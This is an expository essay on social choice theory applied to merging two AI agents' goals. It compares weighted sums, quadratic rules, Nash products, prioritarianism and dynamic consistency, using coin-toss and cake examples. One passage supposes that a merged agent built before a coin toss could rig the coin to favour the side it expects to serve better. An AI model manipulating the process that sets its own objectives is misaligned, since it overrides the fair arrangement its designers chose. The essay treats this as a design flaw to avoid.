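Pareto indifference is a problem for the designers. Suppose a sealed envelope already contains the name of A or B, and both agents think the two names are equally likely. The merged agent can give the whole prize to whoever is named, or hold a toss for a prize of 0.95. A and B each expect 0.5 from the envelope and 0.475 from the toss, so both prefer the envelope. The merged agent values the envelope at 1 and the toss at 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, so it holds the toss.

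The designers could avoid this case by giving the bonus to any method with even odds, including the envelope. But then the bonus depends only on the probabilities, so over ordinary outcomes the agent behaves exactly like one that violates the independence axiom. It counts as maximizing expected utility only because of how the outcomes are labeled. Karni raises a related objection to Broome's approach, one that Broome had also noticed. Whether it was fair that A won depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, so fairness may not be a property of A's winning.

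Bradley and Stefánsson build this dependence into their chance-sensitive utility theory, in which an agent can value chances as well as results, and the value of a result can depend on the lottery P that produced it. The value of the lottery is then the sum of V(z, P) × P(z) over the possible results z, where V(z, P) is the value of getting z from P. A's winning by a fair toss can be worth more than A's winning for certain, so the agent can prefer the toss. *Counterfactual Desirability* argues more generally that preferences that depend on what could have happened can still maximize desirability.

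So the merged agent can prefer the fair lottery and still maximize an expected value, in a broad enough sense. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that their theory may permit too much without further constraints. The theory also doesn't remove the conflict with Pareto indifference. If A and B don't value chances in this way, the merged agent's concern for chances is still an addition to what they want.

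### A utility function that depends on the coin

A more direct way to build the toss into the agent is to create the agent first and then let the coin choose the agent's goal. A commenter in the 2013 thread attributed this idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. To Dai it seemed too much of a hack, though he said it might not be. He asked whether any general method of combining preferences would lead to it.

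Suppose Alice and Bob build an agent before tossing the coin. Its utility is the number of cakes Alice gets if the coin lands heads, and the number Bob gets if it lands tails. With 100 cakes to give away, it values its possible plans as follows:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Merged agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 100 | 50 |
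| Alice if heads, Bob if tails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Bob if heads, Alice if tails | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bob if heads, Alice if tails, with 120 cakes | 60 | 60 | 0 |

This agent maximizes expected utility in the ordinary sense and strictly prefers a fair lottery to giving everything to Alice or to Bob. But it doesn't value fairness, because it ranks the reversed assignment in the fourth row, which is just as fair, as the worst possible plan. Alice and Bob are indifferent between the third and fourth rows, so the agent violates Pareto indifference.

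The last row shows that this can leave both Alice and Bob worse off in expectation. Someone offers the agent 20 extra cakes to reverse the assignment. Alice and Bob would then each expect 60 cakes instead of 50, so both want the agent to accept. It refuses because it cares only about Alice's cakes on heads and only about Bob's on tails, and the reversed plan would give every cake to Bob on heads and to Alice on tails.

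The agent turns down fewer of these offers when the weights are less extreme. Suppose the winner of the coin toss gets weight w, above 1/2, and the loser gets 1 − w. If the offer multiplies the number of cakes by k, the original assignment is worth 100w and the reversed one is worth 100k(1 − w). The agent accepts if k is greater than w/(1 − w). At w = 0.6 this ratio is 1.5, so the agent still turns down the 120 cakes, where k = 1.2. At w = 0.52 the ratio is about 1.08, so the agent accepts them.

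However, the same ratio determines how reliably the agent follows the result of the coin toss. After the toss, it serves the loser instead if each unit of effort produces more than w/(1 − w) times as many cakes for the loser as for the winner. A weight of 0.52 keeps the agent serving the winner despite a difference between delivery chances of 0.95 and 0.94, but not despite a difference of 10%. So the designers have to choose between an agent that follows the result firmly and one that will reverse it for a large enough gain in cakes.

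An agent built before the toss also has a reason to interfere with the coin. In the version that gives the winner all the weight, suppose cakes reach Alice with probability 0.95 and Bob with probability 0.94. The agent expects a utility of 95 after heads and 94 after tails. If it can make the coin land heads without giving up any utility, it will. The small difference in delivery chances then decides the result again, and Bob's chance of winning the toss falls from a half to zero.

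Both problems disappear if the coin lands before Alice and Bob build the agent. The agent can't rig a toss that is already over. If someone offers 20 extra cakes for the reversed assignment before the toss, Alice and Bob can accept the offer themselves and swap sides of the coin. After the toss, if it came up heads, reversing the assignment means giving Bob 120 cakes instead of giving Alice 100. An agent that serves Alice will refuse, but this doesn't go against a unanimous wish, because Alice wants it to refuse.

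They could also build the agent early, keep the coin out of its reach, and prevent it from making any decision until the coin has landed. The drawback comes only from choices whose results depend on the toss. For any other choice, such as whether to repair the oven, an agent waiting for a fair coin ranks the options by half of Alice's expected cakes plus half of Bob's, as an agent with equal weights would.

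### Original agents that value fairness

The three-way conflict depends on the assumption that the original agents care only about their own goals. Dai noticed in the 2013 thread that people may not be like this. Someone who doesn't want their actions to leave anybody worse off could violate the axioms before any merger.

*Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (Borah, 2019) gives an example in which two patients, Tom and Bob, need the same kidney. Tom would rather get the kidney than see Bob get it. But he would prefer a lottery that gives him a 90% chance and Bob a 10% chance to getting it for certain, because he thinks Bob should have some chance. Tom can't be maximizing expected utility if his utility depends only on who gets the kidney. If his utility is higher when he gets it, giving Bob a 10% chance must lower his expected utility.

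Some people behave like Tom. In experiments that Borah cites, one participant has a sum of money and can't split it, but can give another person a chance of getting all of it. A significant share of participants do so, and the average chance they give away is about 10%. The sacrifice is small, and general generosity might explain part of it, but even a generous expected-utility maximizer would give away no chance if they preferred keeping the money to giving it all away.

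Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove that even a weak concern for fair chances conflicts with the independence axiom. Suppose someone likes a division that gives them 8 and another person 5 at least as much as one that gives each of them 7. Now suppose a coin is flipped. On heads, the first person gets 1000 and the other gets nothing. On tails, the first person can have either of the original divisions. Many people might now choose 7 each on tails, because the other person does so badly on heads. But the result on heads is the same either way, so the axiom doesn't allow it to change the choice.

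Fudenberg and Levine examine five leading economic models of people who care about others' payoffs, all designed for situations without risk. None of the models includes a concern for fair chances when extended to lotteries by taking expected utilities. Putting each person's expected income into the formulas instead can add that concern, but it removes any preference for a lottery in which both people win or lose together over one in which exactly one wins. A model can include both concerns only if a person's attitude to their own risks depends on what happens to others.

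Harsanyi's theorem as it stands doesn't apply to agents like Tom, because they violate its first premise. Describing outcomes more finely helps much more here than it did for the merged agent, because the original agents do care how the prize is allocated. Suppose A and B each get utility 1 from having the prize, plus f if a fair toss decided who got it, whether they won or lost. Both can then maximize expected utility over these finer outcomes. Giving the prize to A outright yields expected utilities of (1, 0) for A and B, and a fair toss yields (0.5 + f, 0.5 + f).

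A merged agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of A's and B's utilities can now strictly prefer the fair lottery while still respecting Pareto indifference. If f is 0.1, the toss is worth 0.6 under any weights that sum to 1, while giving the prize to A is worth w and giving it to B is worth 1 − w. The agent prefers the toss for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as for selling the prize and splitting the money. Because A and B both like fair tosses, the middle of the flat part becomes a corner, so they don't need to randomize when they merge.

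Borah reaches a similar conclusion without labelling the outcomes. In this model, people's preferences over lotteries can violate expected utility because people care about fair procedures. Borah separates this concern from their attitudes to risk and gives axioms under which society can still add up the resulting utilities.

A person can value having a chance for reasons other than fairness. In Karni's formula, an even chance of the good is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each person. Karni interprets the extra 0.21 above 0.5 as a sense of fairness, but a selfish person who enjoyed having a chance could have the same utility function. Bradley and Stefánsson show that self-interested attitudes to risk can also count against a lottery. If people dislike risk so much that a chance p is worth only p² times the good, an even chance is worth 0.25 to each. The toss is then worth 0.5 in total, while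 giving the good to one person outright is worth 1.

Karni suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. Three patients with equal claims need one kidney, and patient A chooses between two lotteries. Both give A a 40% chance. The first gives B 60% and C 0%, while the second gives B and C 30% each. If A cares only about getting the kidney, A will be indifferent, as Epstein and Segal's theory predicts. If A strictly prefers the second lottery, the likely reason is that it is fairer to B and C.

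The paperclip AI would be indifferent in A's place. It and the staple AI could make themselves value fair tosses before they merged, and the merged agent would inherit that preference, but this would be a mistake by their present goals. If f were 0.1 for each of them, the merged agent would rather toss a coin for a prize of 0.95 than use the sealed envelope to award the whole prize, so both AIs would expect less of what they now want. Tossing the coin before the merger gives them the same even chances without changing either goal.

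## What would a joint preference for fair chances look like?

An agent that gives up the independence axiom can respect Pareto indifference and still strictly prefer a fair toss. Ranking options by the lower of A's and B's expected utilities does this, but then helping whichever side expects more doesn't raise an option's rank. Economists and philosophers have proposed smoother rules that work in the same two steps.

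### Expectations first, balance second

The merged agent evaluates a lottery by calculating A's expected utility, a, and B's expected utility, b, and combining them with a function F(a, b). This function rises when either number rises. It also favours balance, meaning that if two different pairs of expected utilities are equally good, the pair halfway between them is better than either. Economists call this second property strict quasi-concavity.

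This agent respects Pareto indifference because the formula depends only on a and b. It likes fair tosses because a toss between two options gives each original agent the average of what it would expect from each option. If the two options are equally good for the joint agent but A prefers one and B the other, their values of (a, b) differ, and the toss lies halfway between them, so it is better than both.

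The agent prefers a fair toss only if it averages a and b over the possible results before applying F. With F(a, b) = √a + √b, giving A the prize is worth √1 + √0 = 1, and a fair toss is worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. If the agent applied F to each result and then took the average, the toss would be worth 1, the same as giving the prize outright. A weighted sum gives the same number in either order, so under a weighted sum a toss is never worth more than the better of the two outright gifts.

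### The quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal derive one version of F from axioms. They keep continuity and strong Pareto, and assume that each individual maximizes expected utility. In place of independence they put two other conditions on society's ranking:

- Mixture symmetry: if L and M are equally good, then pL + (1 − p)M is exactly as good as (1 − p)L + pM.
- Randomization preference: if L and M are equally good, but one person strictly prefers L and another strictly prefers M, then an even lottery between L and M is better than either.

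In Diamond's example, mixture symmetry means that a toss with odds of 2 to 1 in A's favour is as good as one with the same odds in B's favour. Independence implies this too, but it also implies that neither toss is better than an outright gift to either patient. Under both new conditions, the even toss is the single best lottery between the two patients.

Epstein and Segal prove that a ranking meets all of these conditions exactly when a quadratic function represents it, one that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave over the feasible set. For two agents, a quadratic function has the form

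F(a, b) = c₁a² + c₂b² + c₃ab + c₄a + c₅b

A quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry. As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected utilities move along a straight line, and along any straight line F traces a parabola or another straight line. A parabola with the same height at both ends is symmetrical about the middle, so p and 1 − p give the same value. Epstein and Segal show that no other kind of function works by using a theorem they had proved with the economist Soo Hong Chew.

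The axioms leave the coefficients open. If the rule must treat two agents alike, a natural choice is

F(a, b) = λ(a² + b²) + 2ab, with λ at least 0 and below 1

At λ = 1 this would be (a + b)², which ranks options exactly as the sum does. At λ = 0 it is twice the product of a and b. In between, the formula equals 2(1 + λ) times

m² − v(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

where m is the mean of the two expected utilities and v is their variance. So λ sets how heavily the rule penalizes a gap between what A and B can expect.

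Most of the restriction to quadratic functions comes from mixture symmetry, which is more debatable than it looks. Epstein and Segal argue that if L and M are equally good, the competing claims balance, so preferring one set of odds to its mirror image would be biased. But the sum of square roots ranks giving A the prize, (1, 0), level with an option that gives each agent 0.25, and still prefers some odds between them to their mirror image. A lottery between the two scores 1.15 if (1, 0) has a 2/3 chance, and 1.12 if it has a 1/3 chance. The formula treats A and B identically, so the difference isn't favouritism. It arises because the first small increases in B's expected utility raise the score the most.

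Epstein and Segal reject a version of the axiom for three equally good options, under which swapping the probabilities of any two never matters. If two of the three options are the same, that version makes every mixture equally good, so a fair toss has no advantage. They consider the two-option version safe because there is no third option to disturb the symmetry.

### The weighted product

In 2022 the researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a different replacement for expected utility, called geometric rationality. For two agents with utilities between 0 and 1, it uses a weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities:

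F(a, b) = aʷ b^(1 − w)

Garrabrant interprets the weight w as the probability that you would turn out to be A if you had forgotten which of the two you were. Ranking social options by a product is an older idea. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces the Nash social welfare function, which ranks options this way, to a 1979 paper by Kaneko and Nakamura, who offered it as an alternative to Harsanyi's sum.

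Maximizing this product gives the Nash bargaining solution when the weights are equal and zero utility is set at the disagreement point. In a randomized merger, the two sides can use that solution once, to set the odds, whereas the merged agent in Garrabrant's proposal keeps using the product as its own standard for every later choice.

In the prize case, b = 1 − a along the frontier. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives w/a = (1 − w)/(1 − a), so a = w, and each agent's chance of the prize equals its weight. With a weight of 0.51, A has a 51% chance of the prize, whereas maximizing a weighted sum would give it to A with certainty.

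For two agents with equal weights, the product is the quadratic rule with λ = 0, so it satisfies mixture symmetry. It generally doesn't if the weights are unequal or there are three or more agents.

Garrabrant defends giving up independence with a story about a married couple, in which the agent is the couple and not either spouse. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob might also get a job in California, which he would like much better than either, while Alice would like it about as much as Boston. The following utilities fit the story:

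| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

If California is not an option and they must pick a city outright, the product favours Boston. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job, in which case they will move to California, and they have to choose a fallback:

- With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The product is 0.36.
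- With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 0.3 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The product is 0.26.

They now prefer Atlanta. Both plans contain the same 80% chance of California, so the independence axiom requires them to rank the fallbacks the same way they ranked the cities. With these numbers, even a 4% chance of California would reverse their choice.

Garrabrant argues that Bob does so well in the California case that it is fair for Alice to get her way otherwise. Whether the couple will still want Atlanta after the job falls through is a separate question about changes of plan.

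Tossing a coin would also help them. If they could use a weighted coin to choose between Atlanta and Boston with no job in prospect, a 45% chance of Atlanta would give the highest product, 0.163. So they initially prefer Boston as the better of two unbalanced options.

One critic pointed out that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize a sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, but the decision in his example was too large for that. The example works only for goods, like a place to live, whose loss one partner can't easily make up to the other.

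### Ex ante prioritarianism

Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as ranking outcomes by the sum of people's well-being after a transformation f that always rises but gets steadily flatter, such as a square root. When outcomes are uncertain, prioritarians have to decide whether to apply f before or after taking expectations. Ex ante prioritarianism applies it after:

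F(a, b) = f(a) + f(b)

Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, gives the same formula for any number of people. If f is the logarithm, the formula becomes log a + log b, which equals log(ab), so it ranks options exactly as the equally weighted product does. The square-root rule used above is another case of this formula.

The rival view, ex post prioritarianism, transforms each person's well-being in every possible result and then takes the expected total. Under this view, Diamond's toss has no value, and the recommended option can go against what everyone wants. Alexandrie discusses a case by the philosopher Toby Ord. One option is a coin toss that leaves two people both at 4 or both at 100, so each expects 52. The other gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for certain. If the transformation is the square root, the ex post score is 12 for the toss and 13 for the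 certain option, so the certain option ranks higher even though both people expect less from it and it is less equal. The ex ante score is 14.4 for the toss and still 13 for the certain option, so the toss ranks higher.

Taking expectations first also has a drawback. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin toss decides whether Carlie gets 80 and Dave 20 or the other way round, and the alternative is 50 each for certain. Any prioritarian thinks 50 each is better than 80 and 20, however the coin lands. But Carlie and Dave both expect 50 under both options, so the ex ante rule ranks the two options equally. No way of extending prioritarianism to uncertain choices can both respect everyone's expectations and always prefer an option that is better in every possible case. The quadratic rule and the product have the same problem, since they also depend only on expectations.

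A sum of transformed expectations has a practical advantage over the quadratic rule when there are more than two agents. Suppose a third agent, C, gets the same utility whatever the merged agent does, and the choice is between giving A 1 and B nothing, or giving each of them 0.45. With λ = 0.5, the quadratic rule favours the even option if C has 0, but favours giving A 1 if C has 1. A merged agent using this rule would need to know every agent's utility, including the utility of agents it can't affect. Under ex ante prioritarianism, C's term is the same for both options and cancels out.

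### How much is a fair chance worth?

The table compares the rules in the prize case, with λ = 0.5 for the quadratic rule and equal weights for the product. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | A gets the prize (1, 0) | Lottery at 30 to 70 (0.3, 0.7) | Fair toss (0.5, 0.5) | Greatest risk to the prize worth taking for a fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 18% |
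| Square roots | 1 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 50% |
| Product | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | anything below 100% |

All three alternatives to the sum rank the fair toss first and the outright gift last, but they differ greatly in how much risk of losing the item they allow for the sake of a fair chance. The last column measures this with a test from *Rational Bargaining* (2026). A device destroys the item with probability c and otherwise awards it by an even lottery, and the question is how large a c we should accept before giving the item outright is better. Each agent's chance of getting the item is (1 − c)/2, so the quadratic rule scores the lottery at 0.75(1 − c)². This equals the 0.5 for an outright gift when c is about 0.18.

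*Rational Bargaining* uses the test to cast doubt on accepting unlimited losses in order to randomize, because only one agent can have the prize. Someone who values fair chances can accept some loss and still find the product's ranking absurd. The product is zero when A gets the prize, the same as when the prize is destroyed, which violates strong Pareto. This violation disappears if every feasible option gives both agents more than zero utility, but a very small chance for one side can still outweigh a large loss for the other.

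Alice and Bob's cakes show the same differences. Alice's deliveries arrive with probability 0.95, and the merged agent has 100 cakes to send. The table gives the number that it sends to Alice:

| Chance that Bob's cakes arrive | Sum | Quadratic | Square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 100 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 66 | 58 | 50 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50 |

Under any of the three rules, a one-point difference in delivery chances no longer decides who gets the cakes. But the product rule gives the same split however large the difference is. When Bob's delivery chance is 0.40, it sends him 50 cakes, of which 20 arrive on average. If those 50 had gone to Alice, an average of 47.5 would have arrived. The quadratic rule sends Bob nothing once his deliveries are half as reliable as Alice's or worse. Someone choosing among these rules has to decide how much waste fairness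 can justify, and a general preference for fair tosses doesn't settle that.

### When a weighted sum makes the same choice

These rules disagree with weighted sums less often than the examples suggest, because every point on the Pareto frontier is optimal for some weights. A short calculation gives the weights that match the product's choice. Let the product with equal weights choose the pair (a\*, b\*), with both numbers above zero, and let (a, b) be any other feasible pair. The feasible set is convex, so the merged agent could also move a small fraction ε of the way from (a\*, b\*) to (a, b). That would change the logarithm of the product by about

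ε(a/a\* + b/b\* − 2)

The change can't be positive, because (a\*, b\*) is the best pair. So a/a\* + b/b\* is at most 2 for every feasible pair, and it equals 2 at (a\*, b\*). This pair therefore also maximizes a weighted sum, with weights proportional to 1/a\* and 1/b\*. The same argument works for the quadratic and square-root rules, with the slopes of F as the weights.

On a curved frontier, the point that maximizes a weighted product of the agents' utilities is also the only point that maximizes the matching weighted sum. Suppose A and B divide a resource, and each one's utility is the square root of its share. A product with a weight of 0.65 on A is highest when A gets 65% of the resource, and so is a sum with a weight of about 0.58 on A, so this choice wouldn't show which rule a merged agent follows. On a flat part of the frontier, the matching sum is the same at every point, but the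 product is still highest at just one.

Garrabrant uses a related fact to connect two moral views, one that maximizes the sum of the agents' utilities and one that maximizes the lower of the two. If both utilities are rescaled so that the outcome that maximizes their equally weighted product gives each agent 1, no feasible outcome has a sum above 2. So no feasible outcome can give both agents more than 1, and the same outcome is optimal under both views.

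But the matching weights depend on everything the agents expect, so they change when the agents' prospects change. Suppose A will receive an extra 0.5 utility from elsewhere, whatever the merged agent does with the resource. Maximizing an equally weighted sum still splits the resource in half. If x is A's share, the product is now (0.5 + √x)√(1 − x), and maximizing it reduces A's share to 35%. Similarly, the chance of California raises Bob's expected utility much more than Alice's, so further gains for him count for less.

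Two sides that merge under fixed weights know that later windfalls won't change those weights. Under the product, each side would have to share the gains from its own good luck. Some agents would welcome this as insurance, but an agent that expects to be lucky might demand better terms before merging.

### Zero points and scales

Whether A's extra 0.5 should count depends on where A's utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for an expected-utility agent. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that moving an agent's zero point can change how options rank by the product of utilities but not by their sum, and that the reverse is true of rescaling an agent's utilities.

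In the prize case, adding 0.5 to all of A's utilities doesn't change which options maximize the sum. But the product becomes (0.5 + p)(1 − p), where p is A's chance, and the value of p that maximizes it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though A's preferences haven't changed.

The couple's violation of independence also depends on the choice of zero point. If Boston and California are set at 0 on Alice's utility scale instead of 0.3, Boston scores 0 and Atlanta scores 0.07, so the couple prefers Atlanta with or without the chance of a job.

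For two agents planning a merger, the disagreement point is an obvious zero point. The merged agent must then exclude options that leave either side below zero, partly because two losses would multiply to a positive number. The product is attractive when nobody can say how one agent's utility compares with another's, as with paperclips and staples. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) reports that if utilities are not comparable between people, the product is the only rule that satisfies a Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, a much-criticized condition on group choice. The zero points must already be fixed, since moving them can change which option has the highest product.

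The symmetric quadratic rule needs comparable scales and fixed zero points. According to Epstein and Segal, it makes sense only if we can say that one person is twice as well off as another. Their theorem doesn't require such comparisons, because different coefficients can make up for a change in one person's scale, but choosing coefficients that treat everyone equally does. Ex ante prioritarianism in general also needs comparisons of how well off people are, though with the logarithm it needs only zero points.

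Paperclip and staple AIs could negotiate the scales and zero points. But those choices affect the formula's result, so the AIs would be bargaining indirectly over that result, much as they would bargain over the odds of a coin.

### Preference or procedure?

Garrabrant defended the couple's choice by asking a critic why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. The critic answered that the product is a procedure for making collective decisions and that calling it a kind of rational preference is misleading. A committee may have good reasons to use a rule that would be irrational for a person, for example because the rule makes it harder for members to cheat. On this view, Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum should count as what the group wants. *Rational Bargaining* likewise applies the expected-utility axioms to fair bargaining and favours a utilitarian rule.

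But individual people also have conflicting desires, and Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for them to be fair to each desire, as the couple is to Alice and Bob.

Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this, because it assumes the independence axiom that Garrabrant rejects. Once its zero points and weights are fixed, each of the three formulas ranks all lotteries completely and transitively, which is much of what we normally require of a preference. But the critic is right that the ranking doesn't show that A and B want it. Two self-interested agents can accept a fair toss as a bargain without wanting their successor to give up 18% of a prize for fairness. If the product only describes their bargain, they can use it to choose the odds and then build an ordinary expected-utility agent. But if they build it into the merged agent as a preference, it will keep affecting that agent's choices long after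 the bargain is over.

### If individuals value chances themselves

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Diamond's judgement can also fit a plain sum of individual values if individuals don't maximize expected utility. If each of two patients values a 50% chance of a kidney more than half as much as the kidney itself, a fair coin toss produces a higher total than giving the kidney to either of them.

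The general condition depends on two quantities. Let c be the certain amount that each person finds as good as an even chance of the good. Let e be the amount that, if everyone had it, a planner would find as good as giving the whole good to one person. If everyone has the same c, and the planner respects what is better for everyone ex ante, a fair toss is better than giving the good to one person outright exactly when e is less than c.

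For expected-utility maximizers, c is 0.5 when amounts are measured in their own utility. A planner who adds up utilities also has e = 0.5, so the toss makes no difference. The quadratic rule in the table lowers e to 0.41, the square-root rule to 0.25 and the product to 0. Bradley and Stefánsson instead keep the planner's sum and let the individuals' attitudes raise c. If half a chance is worth 0.7 of the good to each person, the planner should toss the coin even without caring about equality.

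For a single prize, the two approaches can produce the same formula, √p + √(1 − p), but they can disagree about a choice that affects only one person. Suppose Ann can have either an even chance of the good or 0.6 of its value for certain. If the square root describes Ann's own attitude to chances, the gamble is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to her and she should take it. If it describes only the planner's concern for people who expect less, both Ann and the planner prefer the certain 0.6.

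Some alternatives to expected utility don't raise c. Rank-dependent utility theory lets people give probabilities more or less weight than their face value. Its defenders usually assume that people are cautious, which makes a 1/2 chance worth less than half the good and counts against the toss. Some psychologists and economists instead find that people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. Suppose a 1/3 chance is worth 0.35 of the good and a 1/2 chance is worth 0.45. A planner adding up these values would hold a lottery among three patients, because the total of 1.05 exceeds the value of 1 from giving the good to one patient outright, but not between two, where the total is only 0.9. Fairness seems unlikely to depend on the number of patients in this way.

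Bradley and Stefánsson therefore prefer their own chance-sensitive theory, in which each further increase in a person's chance can be worth less than the one before. They argue that this theory also explains why people dislike bets with unknown odds. They also claim that having a chance is good for people whether or not they want it, which would allow the planner to count chances for someone who doesn't care about them. This claim makes their defence of the toss depend less on psychology, but it gives up the idea that the planner serves only people's own preferences.

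Maximizing a plain sum doesn't always lead to equal chances, either. If a chance p is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob, the total is highest when Ann has a 25% chance and Bob has 75%. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that people's different attitudes can justify a biased lottery, though they note that planners will rarely know enough to design one.

None of this applies to Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, which maximize expected utility. For their merged agent to have a standing preference for fair chances, the designers must build that preference into the function that combines the two utilities.

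## Does valuing fair chances lead to inconsistent choices?

Suppose the merged agent in the prize case prefers a fair toss to giving A the prize outright. It tosses a coin and A wins. It can now give A the prize or toss again, the same two options it had before the toss. If it still prefers to toss, it will keep tossing and nobody will ever get the prize. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum avoids this problem because it never strictly prefers the toss.

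Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe a worse version of the problem. Suppose an agent prefers a coin toss between X and Y to getting X for certain, and prefers X to Y. Before the toss, it plans to accept Y on tails. Once tails comes up, it would rather have X or another toss, so it never accepts Y as planned.

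### Machina's mother

Mark Machina answered the charge of inconsistency in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells his example. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her two children, Abby and Ben. She strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. She tosses the coin and Abby wins. Ben points out that, by her own stated preferences, she would do better to toss again. She answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

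The mother wanted each child to start with an even chance, and another toss would spoil that. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate the effect in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. If she tosses again only when Abby wins, Ben gets the treat whenever he wins the first toss and half the time when he loses it, so his overall chance is three-quarters and Abby's is one-quarter. If she would toss again whoever won, the chances would stay equal, but the first toss would decide nothing and the loser of the second could make the same complaint.

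Ben can reply that the three-quarters figure was his chance before the first toss. His chance is now either zero or a half, and a half is fairer. He and his mother agree about the probabilities but disagree about whether a chance he has already had and lost should still count. On Machina's view, it should. As Dekel and colleagues describe that view, an agent later acts on its original preferences, conditional on the risks it has already borne.

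### Hammond's consequentialism

The economist Peter Hammond turned the charge into a theorem in the 1980s. It concerns decision trees, which have choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where luck does. Bradley and Stefánsson set out three conditions that an agent might meet in such a tree:

- Consequentialism: at each node, the agent's choice depends only on what can still happen from there. This is narrower than the moral theory of the same name.
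- Reduction: the agent ranks plans as it would rank the one-off lotteries that give the same results.
- Dynamic consistency: at each later node, the agent carries out the plan that it judged best at the start.

Together, reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency imply the independence axiom. Suppose that with probability p the agent will get to choose between L and M, and that otherwise it gets N. By reduction, it plans to choose L if it prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N. By consequentialism, once it reaches the choice, it picks L if it prefers L to M, since N is no longer possible. Dynamic consistency requires the plan and the choice to match, so the two preferences must always agree, as the axiom requires. According to an abstract on Hammond's University of Warwick page, consequentialist behaviour must also maximize expected utility if it is continuous.

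For Machina's mother, let L be another toss, M the treat for Abby and N the treat for Ben, with p at one-half. She prefers L to M when she considers them alone. But planning for L gives Ben a three-quarters chance of the treat, while planning for M gives each child a one-half chance, so she prefers the plan with M. She can't meet all three conditions, and she gives up consequentialism.

The theorem is valid, but it can't settle the dispute between Diamond and Harsanyi. Someone who thinks it matters that Ben had a fair chance already denies that only the remaining possibilities count. An opponent of fair lotteries therefore needs a separate reason to ignore past chances. Epstein and Segal report that Hammond himself noted the conflict between consequentialism and ex ante ideas such as fairness.

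The mother could also drop one of the other conditions. Karni, for example, gives up reduction by distinguishing procedures from prospects. Dekel and colleagues list earlier results on dynamic consistency, which range from placing no restriction on preferences to allowing only expected-utility preferences. The results differ because the authors assumed different things about how an agent's preferences carry over from one node to the next.

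### Updated welfare weights

Epstein and Segal replace consequentialism with a rule that looks back. Suppose that with probability α society would have faced a lottery q, but this didn't happen, and it must now choose between r and s. It should prefer r exactly when, at the start, it would have preferred

αq + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)s

For an expected-utility maximizer, this rule and consequentialism always give the same answer. They can differ for a society that values fair chances.

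In Epstein and Segal's example, two people both need one indivisible unit of health and can share two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two are worth 3. Society ranks options by the product of the two expected utilities, W = u₁u₂. Its best plan is to toss a fair coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7.

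Now suppose person 1 wins the health. The table shows the score of each option society has next, under the original W and under an updated function W\*. The first two rows are Epstein and Segal's comparison, and the other two use the same formulas.

| After person 1 wins | u₁ | u₂ | W = u₁u₂ | W\* = u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of money each, as planned | 12 | 2 | 24 | 172 |
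| Both units to person 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 156 |
| Both units to person 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 156 |
| Toss again for the health, one unit each | 7 | 7 | 49 | 147 |

If society keeps using W, it abandons the plan and gives all the money to person 2 to make up for losing the toss, because 30 is more than 24. If it can still take back the health, it prefers to toss again. But this flexibility makes both people worse off at the start, because if the loser always gets all the money, each expects (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 instead of 7. Both would accept a small loss to stop society from helping whichever of them loses.

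The numbers 12 and 2 in W\* come from the result that didn't happen. If person 2 had won, person 1 would have ended up with 2 and person 2 with 12. Adding those amounts to what each person actually gets, and multiplying, gives

(u₁ + 2)(u₂ + 12) = u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ + 24

The constant 24 doesn't affect the ranking, so W\* is the original product applied to both possible results of the toss. A little extra utility for the loser counts six times as much as the same amount for the winner under W, but equally under W\*, because the loser's good prospects before the toss balance the winner's good fortune after it.

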